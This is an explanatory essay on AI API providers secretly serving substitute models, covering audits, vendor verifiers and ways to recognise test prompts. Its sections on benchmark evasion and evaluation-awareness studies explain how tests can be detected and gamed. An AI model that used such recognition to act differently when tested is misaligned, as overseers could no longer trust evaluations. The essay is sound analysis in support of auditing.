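Zhang and colleagues checked the method on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. It wrongly flagged the advertised model in 3% of trials and missed the substitute in 5%. At a 3% false-alarm rate, testing 24 endpoints that all served the advertised model would produce about one false alarm, so false alarms alone are unlikely to explain eleven mismatches.

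Some of the mismatches look like cost cutting, since Qwen2.5-7B, GLM-4-9B and Gemma-2-9B are small open-weight models that cost very little to run. But four of the eleven endpoints matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, which would usually cost the reseller more. Service A could still have made money, because it charged $2.90 per million output tokens for Gemini-2.0-flash, about seven times Google's price for that model, while Google charged $2.50 for Gemini-2.5-flash. Service E charged only $0.29 for Gemini-2.0-flash and would have lost money buying the newer model at Google's price.

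Zhang and colleagues use the phrase "deceptive model claim" when a service sells an endpoint under one model's name but its fingerprint matches another. They don't mean the phrase to imply intent, and they say that a match to another model supports a substitution without proving it. A reseller may not know what its supplier is running. Service E bought from more than 54 suppliers and labelled some of its endpoints as distilled (trained to imitate another model), degraded or of undisclosed origin. Zhang and colleagues tested eight of its endpoints, all labelled as official, and two failed the fingerprint check.

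Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between an endpoint's price and its loss of accuracy, though 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a moderate one. A fingerprint mismatch didn't predict a loss of accuracy across all 24 endpoints either. When they left out the three Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints, a mismatch was associated with a loss of about 7.7 points.

### When the score and the fingerprint disagree

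The GPT-4o-mini sold by service H matched Qwen2.5-7B. To see whether a benchmark would have exposed that swap, Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves with the same prompts and settings:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 44.61% | 42.93% | 1.68 points |
| AIME 2025 | 14.44% | 3.33% | 11.11 points |

A tester who used only GPQA would almost certainly have passed the substitute. Reliably detecting a gap of 1.68 points takes about 13,700 questions, by the formula given earlier for separate runs, and GPQA Diamond has 198. Detecting the AIME gap takes about 100 questions. Even on AIME, the comparison rests on few correct answers, 13 out of 90 against 3, because neither model can solve most of the problems. A set of easier mathematics questions might separate the two models better.

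The model that services A and E offered as GPT-5 had a fingerprint matching GLM-4-9B, yet its AIME score was only 2.22 to 7.78 points below GPT-5's official one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can sometimes score about as well as the claimed model on standard benchmarks. That is hard to believe here, since Qwen2.5-7B, which is only slightly smaller than GLM-4-9B, solved almost none of the same problems. The fingerprints were also poor matches for GLM-4-9B, at distances of 20.88 and 23.50, whereas OpenAI's own API was 13.14 from the stored GPT-5 fingerprint. The fingerprinting may have misidentified the model, or different models may have answered the fingerprinting prompts and the mathematics problems.

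These two GPT-5 endpoints probably still differed from OpenAI's, because a separate statistical comparison of the wording of their AIME answers also found a difference. One possible cause is that the models reasoned for less time. In an earlier, exploratory measurement, the tokens that services A and E returned for GPQA were worth 38% and 36% as much, at OpenAI's prices, as those from the official API. Zhang and colleagues don't rely on this measurement, and the figure for service H, whose GPT-5 passed the fingerprint check, was also low, at 52%.

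Gemini-2.5-flash passed the identity check at all three services, although the match at service A was loose, but it still lost about 47 points on MedQA. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers used the real model but turned off or sharply reduced its reasoning to save money. The model would then score lower but still pass the identity check.

Other results in the audit count against this explanation. DeepSeek-Chat doesn't reason before it answers, yet it scored about 73% on MedQA through DeepSeek's own API, so a lack of reasoning wouldn't obviously lower a capable model's score to 37%. Reduced reasoning should also have made the AIME answers obviously worse, but the comparison of wording found no difference on AIME between Gemini-2.5-flash from Google and from any of the three resellers. That comparison misses nearly a fifth of substitutions, so the evidence is only suggestive.

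The three resellers failed in very similar ways. On MedQA, each reseller and Google were both right or both wrong on 49.65%, 49.57% and 49.65% of questions, respectively. This suggests a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier or a setting that all three handled badly. Zhang and colleagues mention wrong parameters, shortened prompts and hidden changes to prompts as possible causes. The scores aren't enough to identify the cause, but they revealed a serious fault in endpoints that an identity check alone would have passed.

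### Moonshot's tests of companies that host Kimi

The developer of an open-weight model has a reason to test its hosts, because customers may blame the model when a host runs it badly. Moonshot AI started a public test, the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, after complaints about its model Kimi K2. Customers use Kimi K2 largely for agents, which work by calling tools. In a tool call, the model returns a structured request, such as a web search with its search terms, and a program carries it out.

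The test sends 4,000 requests to each service and to Moonshot's own API. It first measures whether the model calls a tool on the same requests in both places, using a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × (requests where both called a tool) / (tool calls by the service + tool calls by Moonshot's API).

Because the model chooses its tokens partly at random, Moonshot's API doesn't fully agree even with itself. On repeated runs it averaged 84% for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 and 76% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version. Moonshot therefore accepts scores above 80% and 73%. The second measure is the share of tool calls that follow the format specified in the request. These are some of the results for the September version, from November 15, 2025:

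| Service or engine | F1 | Tool calls | Calls in a valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's API | reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 80% or more | 1,365 | 100% |
| vLLM (engine) | 80% or more | 1,325 | 76.00% |
| SGLang (engine) | 80% or more | 1,269 | 73.13% |
| Together | 80% or more | 1,266 | 71.96% |
| Groq | 69.52% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 644 | 84.47% |

Of the 12 hosts that Moonshot tested with this version, Groq and Nebius fell below the pass mark for F1. Nebius made about half as many tool calls as Moonshot's API, and the F1 formula implies that only about 485 of them were on requests where Moonshot's API also called a tool. Chutes called tools too often with Kimi K2 Thinking, on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests against 1,958 for Moonshot's API, and its F1 was 68.10%. It made nearly all the calls that Moonshot's API made, plus roughly 1,700 others.

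A provider could do well with one model and worse with the next. All of DeepInfra's tool calls were valid with the September version of Kimi K2, but only 86.91% were valid with Kimi K2 Thinking.

### Genuine models with faulty software

None of these figures shows whether a host had substituted another model, because a genuine model can also score badly. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that an engineer ran Moonshot's test on the published Kimi K2 parameters, using the inference engine vLLM. The engineer's copy made 218 valid tool calls, while Moonshot's API had made 1,286 in an earlier round of the test. To someone who saw only the results, the copy would have looked like a much weaker model.

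The engineer traced the failure to three faults:

- **A missing marker.** Each prompt should have ended with a marker telling the model that it was its turn to reply. vLLM discarded the setting that adds the marker, so the model often carried on the conversation as plain text.
- **Stray text in the prompt.** When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list. The template that assembles the prompt was written for plain text, so it inserted the list's computer code into the conversation.
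- **A strict parser.** The software that reads tool calls expected each one to have an identifier in an exact format. If an earlier part of the conversation used a different format, the model sometimes copied it, and vLLM threw away a call that was otherwise valid.

After Moonshot fixed the template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 and the F1 score reached 83.57%, which is about what Moonshot's API scores when compared with itself. Another 318 calls were still invalid, and the engineer found that the model was sometimes calling tools that the current request hadn't offered. Moonshot's API uses additional software to block such calls.

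The official API is a demanding reference because it combines the model with software that Moonshot didn't publish with the parameters. Four hosts of the September version (Volc, Baseten, AtlasCloud and Together) returned valid calls between 71.96% and 72.86% of the time, close to the 73.13% and 76.00% in Moonshot's table for two common engines. The simplest explanation is that these hosts ran the genuine model without the extra software, though the figures don't prove it.

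If a tester's own genuine copy of the model makes the same kinds of error at about the same rate as the service, the service's errors are weak evidence that it is running another model. Formatting errors are also weaker evidence than wrong answers to hard questions, since a small bug can produce hundreds of them. Moonshot's newer test, described by Kimi, first checks whether the service enforces the right settings and runs the benchmarks only if it does. Checking the settings also matters to customers, because a host can usually fix a configuration fault once someone reports it.

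### The same model at different hosts

Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests models and the services that offer them, runs GPQA Diamond 16 times and AIME 2025 32 times on each service offering gpt-oss-120b. It publishes the lowest, middle and highest results, so readers can see how much each service varies from run to run. In the company's first comparison of the model's hosts, which Willison (2025) highlighted in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, results differed most on AIME.

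Amazon's service Bedrock was among the weaker hosts. Durner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that it trailed the leading service by 6.3 percentage points on GPQA and by 10% on AIME, where Google's Vertex AI had the same shortfall. Sixteen runs of GPQA Diamond give 3,168 answers per service, enough that chance would rarely produce a gap above 2.5 points between two services running the same model. The leader of a large group has usually had some luck, so the real gap may have been a little smaller than 6.3 points. Durner adds that testers later measured higher scores, which suggests that someone found and fixed a fault. Amazon also had no obvious reason to substitute anything for the model, which OpenAI had just released for free.

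How the tester runs a benchmark can matter as much as which host runs the model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the same model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, depending on how the test was configured. That range is about as wide as Bedrock's shortfall. Popular testing programs word the questions differently and set the temperature to 0, 0.5 or 1. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, bugs and instability at API providers are the largest source of errors in evaluations, especially for new models. Someone who tests a service in the week a model comes out should therefore repeat the test later before accusing anyone.

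These faults can also mislead people about open-weight models in general. *How far behind are open models* points out that researchers who keep a benchmark private may run open Chinese models through outside hosts that promise not to store the questions. If those hosts run the models badly, the models will look further behind the best proprietary ones than they are.

Some hosts disclose that they use lower precision through a label such as "FP8" or "Turbo", and *Token Arena* treats this differently from an unexplained change. It compares each service's answers to 1,024 prompts with those from the developer's API and marks the service as faithful, as drifted, or as quantized or modified. The last category covers both a compressed copy and a different model, because the comparison doesn't distinguish between them.

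### Differences that the scores missed

Services with similar scores can still behave differently. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash through DeepSeek's own API and six other services in August 2026. They sent each service 12 prompts asking the model to choose between digits, 50 times each, and compared each digit's frequency with the probabilities from DeepSeek's API. A second round of requests to DeepSeek matched those probabilities, but the results from all six other services differed from them by far more than chance would explain.

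GPQA Diamond didn't reveal this. The seven scores ranged from 69.7% to 74.7%, a difference of ten questions out of 198, and each score had a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Wu and colleagues also ran the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which can take many steps. In the table, a distance of zero means the digits came up as often as DeepSeek's probabilities predicted.

| Service | Distance from DeepSeek's probabilities | Terminal-Bench tasks passed (of 89) |
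|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −0.001 | 48 |
| Aliyun | 0.570 | 45 |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 52 |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 | 38 |
| Volcengine Ark | 0.159 | 53 |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 33 |
| DeepInfra (FP8) | 0.119 | 46 |

Services whose digit choices were further from DeepSeek's didn't consistently pass fewer tasks. Aliyun's choices were the furthest, but it passed almost as many tasks as DeepSeek, and two other services that clearly differed from DeepSeek passed more. Wu and colleagues say their test can't identify what a service changed. Only DeepInfra stated its precision, so the others may have used a different precision, engine, setting or version.

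DigitalOcean had the lowest pass rate, and its results worsened as the tasks grew longer. It passed 82.6% of the quarter of tasks that needed the fewest requests to the model, compared with an average of 76.5% for five of the other services. On the quarter that needed the most requests, it passed 13.6%, compared with an average of 28.2% for the same five. Wu and colleagues suggest that occasional bad answers do more harm in long tasks because each step is another chance for one to occur. They had also asked each service for 20 long passages, and DigitalOcean's varied the most in how far they departed from what DeepSeek's model would be expected to write.

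StreamLake's results weaken that explanation, since its passages varied nearly as much and it passed more tasks than DeepSeek. Of DigitalOcean's 56 failures, 47 happened because the agent ran out of time, so slow service may be the main reason. Wu and colleagues ran the two kinds of test at different times and don't claim to have found the cause. Whatever the cause, a customer with long tasks would have had a bad experience that GPQA scores would not have predicted.

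Benchmarks are especially likely to miss faults that come and go. In 2025, a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. If the misrouted answers had scored 10 points lower than usual on a benchmark where the model normally scored 80%, a test run during that hour would have shown an average fall of only 1.6 points. Detecting that fall reliably with two separate runs would have taken about 10,000 questions in each, all sent within the hour. A test on another day might have found nothing, even though the users whose requests were misrouted had good reason to complain.

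## How can a provider recognise test questions and pass the test?

A benchmark test works only if the service treats the tester's questions like everyone else's. A provider that knows which questions testers use can compare each incoming prompt with them. If a prompt matches, the provider sends it to the claimed model, or returns an answer that the claimed model gave earlier. A substitute model answers all other prompts. Cai and colleagues call this tactic "benchmark evasion". They present it as something a provider could do, and don't report finding a provider that does it.

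The tactic works against any fixed, published prompt, including "What model are you?" The provider can also return the claimed model's log probabilities for these prompts, so requesting them along with the answers doesn't help. The essay *The API Is a Two-Way Mirror* compares this to Volkswagen cars that detected emissions tests and ran cleanly only during them.

Stored answers cost less than running the claimed model but are easier to detect. At ordinary temperatures a model seldom writes the same long solution twice, so a service that returned eight identical solutions to an AIME problem would look suspicious. The provider would need many stored answers to each question, in the proportions that the claimed model produces. *AgentProv* (2026), which tests models by how they use tools, likewise concludes that a provider can replay the right mix of answers undetected only for prompts it recognises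 and for which it already holds the claimed model's distribution. Sending the question to the claimed model avoids this difficulty because that model then generates the answers, with whatever settings the tester chose.

A substitute can also do well on a public benchmark because its training data contained the questions. Wu and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, known as benchmark contamination. It can happen by accident and without routing, but it similarly makes the test score overstate how well the substitute handles new prompts.

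### What gives a test away

The clearest sign of a test is a prompt that contains a published question word for word. Ordinary customers seldom send one, so a provider that looks only for exact matches will rarely mistake a customer's prompt for a test. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which proposes a different test of a model's identity, sorts dishonest providers into three tiers. Some substitute a model without looking at the prompts. Others recognise known test prompts and send those to the claimed model. The most sophisticated try to imitate the claimed model's answers even to prompts they haven't seen. A tester who sends unaltered questions from a public benchmark can expect to catch only providers in the first tier.

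A provider can also search for prompts that are close in meaning to a published question, so changing a few words may not hide the question. This method flags ordinary prompts by mistake more often, such as a student's question about a similar physics problem.

A provider can recognise a test by its template even when it has never seen the question. Many benchmark prompts consist of a short problem, four lettered options and an instruction about how to answer. New questions in this layout are therefore easier to recognise than a tester may expect.

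A provider can also recognise a test from the pattern of requests. Cai and colleagues mention repeated prompts as a sign of an audit, and *The API Is a Two-Way Mirror* adds a sudden run of hard questions from one account. A full pass through MMLU is about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, which few customers would send. Once the provider recognises one question, it can treat everything from that account as a test from then on.

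A test has more statistical power if the tester sends more questions, repeats them, keeps the template fixed and finishes within a few days, but each of these choices also makes the test easier to recognise.

A provider could also pass the test without trying to recognise test questions. To save money, it might send easy prompts to a smaller model and only hard ones to the claimed model. Benchmark questions are usually harder than everyday requests, so a tester would mostly reach the claimed model while many customers would not. If the provider doesn't disclose this routing, it is still a substitution, but it isn't evidence of a plan to deceive testers.

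### Why the test gives no information about other prompts

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes such a provider with a routing function, q(x), the chance that prompt x goes to the substitute. The earlier account of mixed routing called this chance r(x). Here it can depend on the customer's past requests as well as on the prompt. Where q(x) is 0, the claimed model writes all the answers, so they follow its distribution exactly and no analysis of them can reveal the substitute.

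The tester estimates the average of q(x) over the test prompts, but customers care about its average over their own prompts. If the provider can tell the two sets of prompts apart, the test average may be 0 while the customer average is anything from 0 to 1. Sending another 10,000 questions from the same benchmark would only make the estimate of the test average more precise.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same argument about safety tests. A model may give no harmful answers in a test of any size and still give them to nearly all real prompts, if the prompts that cause harm are very rare in the test and common in use. Any conclusion about real use therefore needs an assumption about how the test prompts relate to real ones.

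Kaur also measured how much benchmark prompts can differ from what users send, using two collections of harmful requests (AdvBench and HarmBench) and 9,089 real user queries. Compared by words, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. A comparison by meaning gave almost the same figures, 0.19 and 0.055. Harmful requests are unusual, so these numbers may not apply to mathematics or general knowledge questions.

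Audit designers often have to assume that the provider can't recognise their tests. *IMMACULATE* (2026), for example, assumes that the provider cheats on at least 10% of queries and can't distinguish the auditor's requests from normal users' requests. The second assumption is plausible for an auditor who sends varied, ordinary-looking prompts, but not for one who sends a published benchmark. Zhu and colleagues instead require test prompts to look like ordinary traffic, and they rate benchmark comparisons as not robust to a dishonest provider.

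### What a gamed score looks like

Recognition doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a host advertises Llama-3-70B, gives ordinary users Llama-3-8B, and recognises a share d of the test questions. If the questions it misses are about as hard as the rest, the tester can expect a score of

d × (claimed model's score) + (1 − d) × (substitute's score).

The larger model scored 78.17 on MMLU and the smaller one scored 62.76. If the host recognises 95% of the questions and sends only those to the larger model, the expected score is 0.95 × 78.17 + 0.05 × 62.76, or about 77.4. That is only 0.77 points below the larger model's score, even though ordinary users always get the smaller model. The table applies the earlier formula for two separate runs, with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power.

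| Share of questions recognised | Score the tester sees | Shortfall in points | Questions needed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.8 | 15.4 | 134 |
| 50% | 70.5 | 7.7 | about 500 |
| 80% | 75.1 | 3.1 | about 2,950 |
| 90% | 76.6 | 1.5 | about 11,500 |
| 95% | 77.4 | 0.77 | about 45,600 |
| 99% | 78.0 | 0.15 | about 1.1 million |

The figures for 50% and 80% are the same as those for a provider that sends a random half or fifth of all requests to the substitute, because the tester receives the same mixture either way. Ordinary users would get the claimed model four times out of five if a random fifth of requests went to the substitute, but they never get it from a provider that reserves it for requests it recognises as test questions.

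A tester with a reference run can do better than the table suggests by asking both services the same questions. Llama-3-70B's full MMLU score varied by about 0.14 points between runs. If the gamed service's score varied about as little, one full pass on each service would usually be enough to detect the 0.77-point shortfall.

The tester would then have to rule out an innocent cause for the shortfall, and genuine copies of a model can easily differ by that much when they run on different inference engines. If the tester allows 2 points for such differences, the host passes once it recognises about 87% of the questions.

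The host fails to recognise 5% of the MMLU questions, or about 700. Its score on those is about 15 points too low, and testing it on 134 of them would be enough to expose it. But the tester doesn't know which 700 they are, and averaging them with the other 13,300 hides the shortfall.

### How easily can test prompts be told from real ones?

A provider needs only a copy of the questions to recognise an unaltered public benchmark. For reworded or private questions, it has to rely on more general clues. The best evidence about those clues comes from safety researchers, who worry that a model may behave better when it notices a test. They therefore measure how well models can tell tests from real use, which is close to the task a provider would face.

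At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked the model GPT-5.2 to classify complete exchanges as tests or real use:

| Source of the exchanges | Classified as tests |
|---|---|
| SWE-Bench (public programming tasks) | 100.00% |
| AIME (public mathematics problems) | 99.93% |
| MonorepoBench (private programming tasks) | 99.51% |
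| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% |

The private tests were almost as easy to recognise as the public ones, so keeping questions secret didn't make them look like real use. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious signs in the format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests seemed to come from people casually testing ChatGPT or asking for help with schoolwork.

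A provider probably couldn't match these results. GPT-5.2 was given the answers as well as the prompts, but a provider has to choose a model before there is an answer. Running a model like GPT-5.2 on every request could also cost more than the substitution saved. Williams and colleagues also left API traffic out of their sample. Programs that use an API often send the same template thousands of times, so their requests may look more like a benchmark than ChatGPT conversations do.

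Much simpler tools can recognise a standard template. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a basic classifier on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B as it read prompts. The classifier labelled 98.8% of prompts from MMLU, GSM8K and the science benchmark ARC as tests, and none of the ordinary chat prompts. These figures were measured on its training prompts, so they overstate how well it would classify new ones.

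Results on other prompts show that the classifier was responding to a prompt's layout rather than its purpose. When Devbunova had ordinary prompts rewritten in a benchmark format, the classifier labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect. The classifier labelled none of the prompts from a dialogue benchmark as tests, since these read like conversation.

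Devbunova then trained a second classifier on all these groups except the formal rewrites. It flagged 98.5% of the standard benchmark prompts and all of the dialogue ones as tests, and wrongly flagged only 7.2% of the rewritten ordinary prompts. Devbunova concludes that the classifier had learned to recognise the context of a test. It may instead have learned to tell these particular datasets apart, since it flagged none of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which are also tests.

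Tests that don't use a standard template also vary in how easily they can be recognised. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) applied a similar classifier to four sets of prompts designed to study deception. The classifier labelled every prompt in one set as a test, but only 37% in another, whose entries were short and resembled real situations.

The task looks harder in a broader comparison. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

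False alarms seem to account for much of the difficulty. In a separate comparison, the models classified real transcripts, mostly from coding agents, as tests about half the time. The result also depended on which model had written the answers in the transcript, a clue that a provider wouldn't have when deciding where to send a prompt. However, Li and colleagues warn that their real transcripts, which they had to assemble from public sources, are unlikely to match any one provider's traffic. A provider has its own customers' prompts to compare with.

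Models can distinguish tests from real conversations even when the tests are designed to look realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed models a simulated safety test beside a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the test half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 chose it in 2% of pairs, and in 7% after the researchers used extra computing to make the tests more realistic. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure rose from 10% to 26%. The models were comparing long exchanges side by side, which gave them far more evidence than a single short question would.

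### What the provider pays and saves

When a provider mistakes an ordinary prompt for a test, the customer gets the claimed model and the provider loses the saving on that request. The reseller in the earlier example charges DeepSeek's V4 Pro price but buys V4.1 Flash, keeping 19 yuan per million output tokens. If it wrongly flagged 5.38% of its traffic, as in OpenAI's measurement, it would still keep about 18 yuan.

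A poorer detector reduces the saving but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the detector has an AUROC of 0.89, the best that Li and colleagues found, and its ratings of tests and of real prompts follow bell curves of equal width. It would have to flag about 46% of ordinary prompts to catch 95% of the tests. The reseller would still keep about 10 yuan per million tokens, before paying for the detector.

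The provider also needs access to the claimed model. A host that runs its own hardware would have to keep Llama-3-70B loaded even on days when nobody sends a test, which could use up much of a small host's saving. A reseller can buy the claimed model's answers by the token when it needs them, and a large host may already be running the model for other customers.

Checking every prompt takes time, but it is clearly practical, since Anthropic openly screens each request to Claude Fable 5 and diverts some to another model. Response times are a more awkward problem for the provider. The claimed model and the substitute probably run at different speeds, so recognised questions may take noticeably longer to answer, while stored answers may come back too fast. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* shows how a tester can statistically compare response times between requests meant to benefit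 from a provider's earlier work and requests that can't. The same method might expose stored answers, but a provider could delay them, and response times also vary with how busy the service is.

The provider has to update its list of questions as new benchmarks appear. If the share of test questions it recognises drops from 95% to 80%, the number of questions a tester needs falls from 45,600 to 2,950. A service that matched the published score on MMLU but fell 15 points short on a benchmark released last month would also attract attention.

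The greatest risk for an established company may be the evidence it creates. It can blame a quantized copy on a configuration mistake, or a switch to a smaller model on heavy demand. A rule that sends only benchmark questions to the better model would be much harder to explain. Employees have to write and maintain that rule, and any of them could reveal it. In a lawsuit such as the proposed class action against Perplexity, records of such a rule would be strong evidence of intent.

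An anonymous reseller, like those behind most of the shadow APIs, has much less to lose, because customers would struggle to sue someone they can't identify. But it may see little point in preparing for benchmarks if few of its customers run them.

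## Is there evidence that providers do this?

As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented case, whether from a leaked routing rule, a court finding or a published audit, of an AI provider recognising benchmark questions and sending them to a better model than its customers get. Researchers who test hosted models treat the tactic as an attack that a good test should withstand. *The API Is a Two-Way Mirror* explains how a provider could do it, but doesn't name one that has.

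That is only weak reassurance, because a provider that does this well would pass the tests that most auditors run.

### What the audits would have caught

The clearest outside evidence would come from sending one service, in the same week, both a published benchmark and new questions of the same kind and difficulty. The tester would also run both sets on a genuine copy of the model. If the service matched the copy on the published questions but scored well below it on the new ones, quantization or faulty software would be unlikely to explain the gap, since either should lower both scores. However, the service might be running a substitute model that had seen the published questions in training, rather than recognising the test.

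The shadow API audit wasn't designed this way, but it does show that some resellers weren't protecting their scores on a public benchmark. Whatever the cause, Gemini-2.5-flash lost about 47 points on MedQA at all three services. MedQA had been public for years, so a reseller with even a crude list of test questions could have included it.

The audit reveals much less about the endpoints that did well. Zhang and colleagues checked each of the 24 for four warning signs: a fingerprint mismatch, differently worded answers, lower accuracy and unstable response times. Eleven had at least three, nine had one or two, and four had none. Those four may have been honest, but the benchmarks and the fingerprinting method were both public, so a reseller that recognised the prompts could have produced the same clean result. Zhang and colleagues say that passing their tests means only that they found no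 evidence of substitution, which does not prove that the model is authentic.

One result in the audit resembles test recognition. The GPT-5 sold by services A and E scored close to OpenAI's on AIME, even though its fingerprint resembled a much smaller model's. A reseller that sent AIME problems to GPT-5 and everything else to the small model would produce this pattern. But the wording of the AIME answers also differed from OpenAI's, which shouldn't have happened if GPT-5 had written them under the same settings. In Zhang and colleagues' trials, the wording comparison raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, so false alarms for both services would be a notable coincidence. It is at least as plausible that the fingerprint was misleading.

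Six hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash matched DeepSeek's GPQA score but not its digit choices. They probably ran slightly altered copies of the model, and GPQA had too few questions to show the effect. All six could instead have recognised GPQA, but that is much less likely.

### Resellers whose answers changed

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The researchers chose knowledge questions that the official model answered correctly and several cheaper models got wrong. In the first round, nine resellers received a warning for differing from the official API on at least one of the two models. The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the 36 combinations of reseller and model, and seven gained or lost a warning.

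One reseller's GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than the official API in the first round and 24.8 percentage points lower in the second. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature and Super Bowl LX, played in February 2026, hadn't happened yet, but it answered the same questions correctly on other attempts. Wu, Zhao and colleagues think that some requests may have gone to a model with older knowledge. It looks as if the reseller was splitting requests between models without recognising the test, because a reseller that recognised a question would have sent every attempt at it to the better model.

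Two other resellers' shortfalls on GPT-6 Astra fell sharply, from 18.4 to 0.8 points and from 24.0 to 3.2 points. A reseller that had learned between rounds to spot the testers might improve in this way. But both still fell short on Claude Opus 5, and a reseller that had identified the testers would presumably have protected that score too. Wu, Zhao and colleagues say that changes in routing, model updates or the way resellers assign accounts could explain the improvement. They allow that a reseller might recognise tests, but they didn't test for it.

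Other measurements don't settle the question either. Miao and colleagues can estimate the share of requests sent to a substitute model, but their method assumes that this share is constant. If a reseller recognised their test prompts and sent them all to the claimed model, the estimate would be close to zero.

*Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (BazaarLink Research, 2026) reports signs of substitution at ten of 171 reseller endpoints checked over two weeks in April 2026. Only two of the 149 endpoints with enough data showed these signs persistently. BazaarLink itself sells API access. The true number could be higher, since BazaarLink warns that endpoints may treat test traffic differently, and anyone can read the code of its detection tool. It could also be lower, because BazaarLink tried its method on only six genuine controls. The method flagged none of them, but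 one that wrongly flagged as many as 39% of genuine endpoints would still have a 5% chance of that result.

### Services that hid other behaviour

The nearest thing to direct evidence is a study of malicious code. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., 2026) examined 28 paid and 400 free API routers, which are services that forward requests to AI models. Nine inserted malicious code into the responses. Two attacked only under certain conditions, to avoid detection.

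The operators of those two routers were hiding an attack, not a cheaper model. To do so, they needed software that decided for each request whether to behave normally, and a provider trying to evade benchmarks would need the same thing. The study shows that some anonymous operators are willing and able to behave selectively. Two routers out of 428 is a small number, but it includes only those that Liu and colleagues caught.

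The incentive to recognise tests may be growing. Zhang and colleagues report that several third-party services now use badges to advertise that they have passed model verification, and that new websites let customers check a service themselves. If customers choose resellers by their results on a few well-known checks, resellers gain more by recognising those checks. Zhang and colleagues didn't contact the resellers they audited, because contact could have changed how the endpoints behaved.

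### Other ways a score can mislead

When a provider recognises a test, the serving software does the recognising, so the model doesn't need to know about the test. Several better-known problems with AI benchmarks don't involve this kind of recognition.

When benchmark contamination affects the claimed model itself, every customer gets the same parameters, and a reference run on a genuine copy gives the same inflated score. Comparing the scores would therefore correctly show no substitution, though the model may disappoint customers who chose it for its score.

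A developer can also submit a special version of its model to a leaderboard. In April 2025 Meta announced its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417, which put it second on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta said in the announcement that the score belonged to an experimental chat version, which was not the version it released. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to voters. When LMArena added the released version, it ranked 32nd.

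In the Maverick case, as in test recognition, the people judging the model got a different version from the people downloading it. But Meta didn't need to detect test prompts, since it gave LMArena a separate model under a separate name. LMArena's voters also write their own prompts, so there was no fixed list of questions to recognise. The released parameters were public, so anyone could run them and see that the answers were different, and people noticed within days.

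Finally, the model itself may behave differently when it recognises a test. Any such tendency comes from the model's parameters, so a genuine copy on the tester's own computer has it too, but a provider's routing rule doesn't come with the download. Even if a small model recognises a GPQA question, it may lack the knowledge to answer it, whereas a provider that recognises the question can pass it to a larger model.

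### Graphics cards and phones

Makers of other products have recognised tests many times, and testers often caught them by disguising the test. In 2001 the hardware website HardOCP changed "quake" to "quack" throughout the program for Quake III, a game that reviewers used to compare graphics cards. ATI's Radeon 8500 card then ran the game more slowly, because ATI's driver, the software that controls the card, had been detecting the game by its name and reducing image quality to gain speed.

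In 2003, Futuremark accused NVIDIA of cheating on its graphics benchmark, 3DMark03. The benchmark always moved its camera along the same path, and NVIDIA's driver skipped parts of the scene that the camera would never show. When Futuremark released a new version that the driver didn't recognise, the score of one NVIDIA card fell by 24.1%, while that of a competing ATI card fell by 1.9%. A few weeks after the accusation, Futuremark and NVIDIA issued a joint statement that described the driver's behaviour as an optimisation for a specific application. An AI provider could similarly claim that it was only sending hard questions to a larger model.

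Phone makers used the same trick. In 2013 the news site Ars Technica found that Samsung's Galaxy Note 3 ran all its processor cores at full speed whenever a popular benchmark app was open. The phone's multi-core score on the benchmark Geekbench 3 was about 20% higher than on a copy that the journalists had renamed but not otherwise changed. In 2018 UL, which owned the benchmark 3DMark, tested phones from Huawei and Oppo with a private version of 3DMark. Some of them scored more than 40% higher on the public version, although the tests were the same. UL removed the phones from its rankings. A Huawei executive told the technology site AnandTech that other manufacturers did the same.

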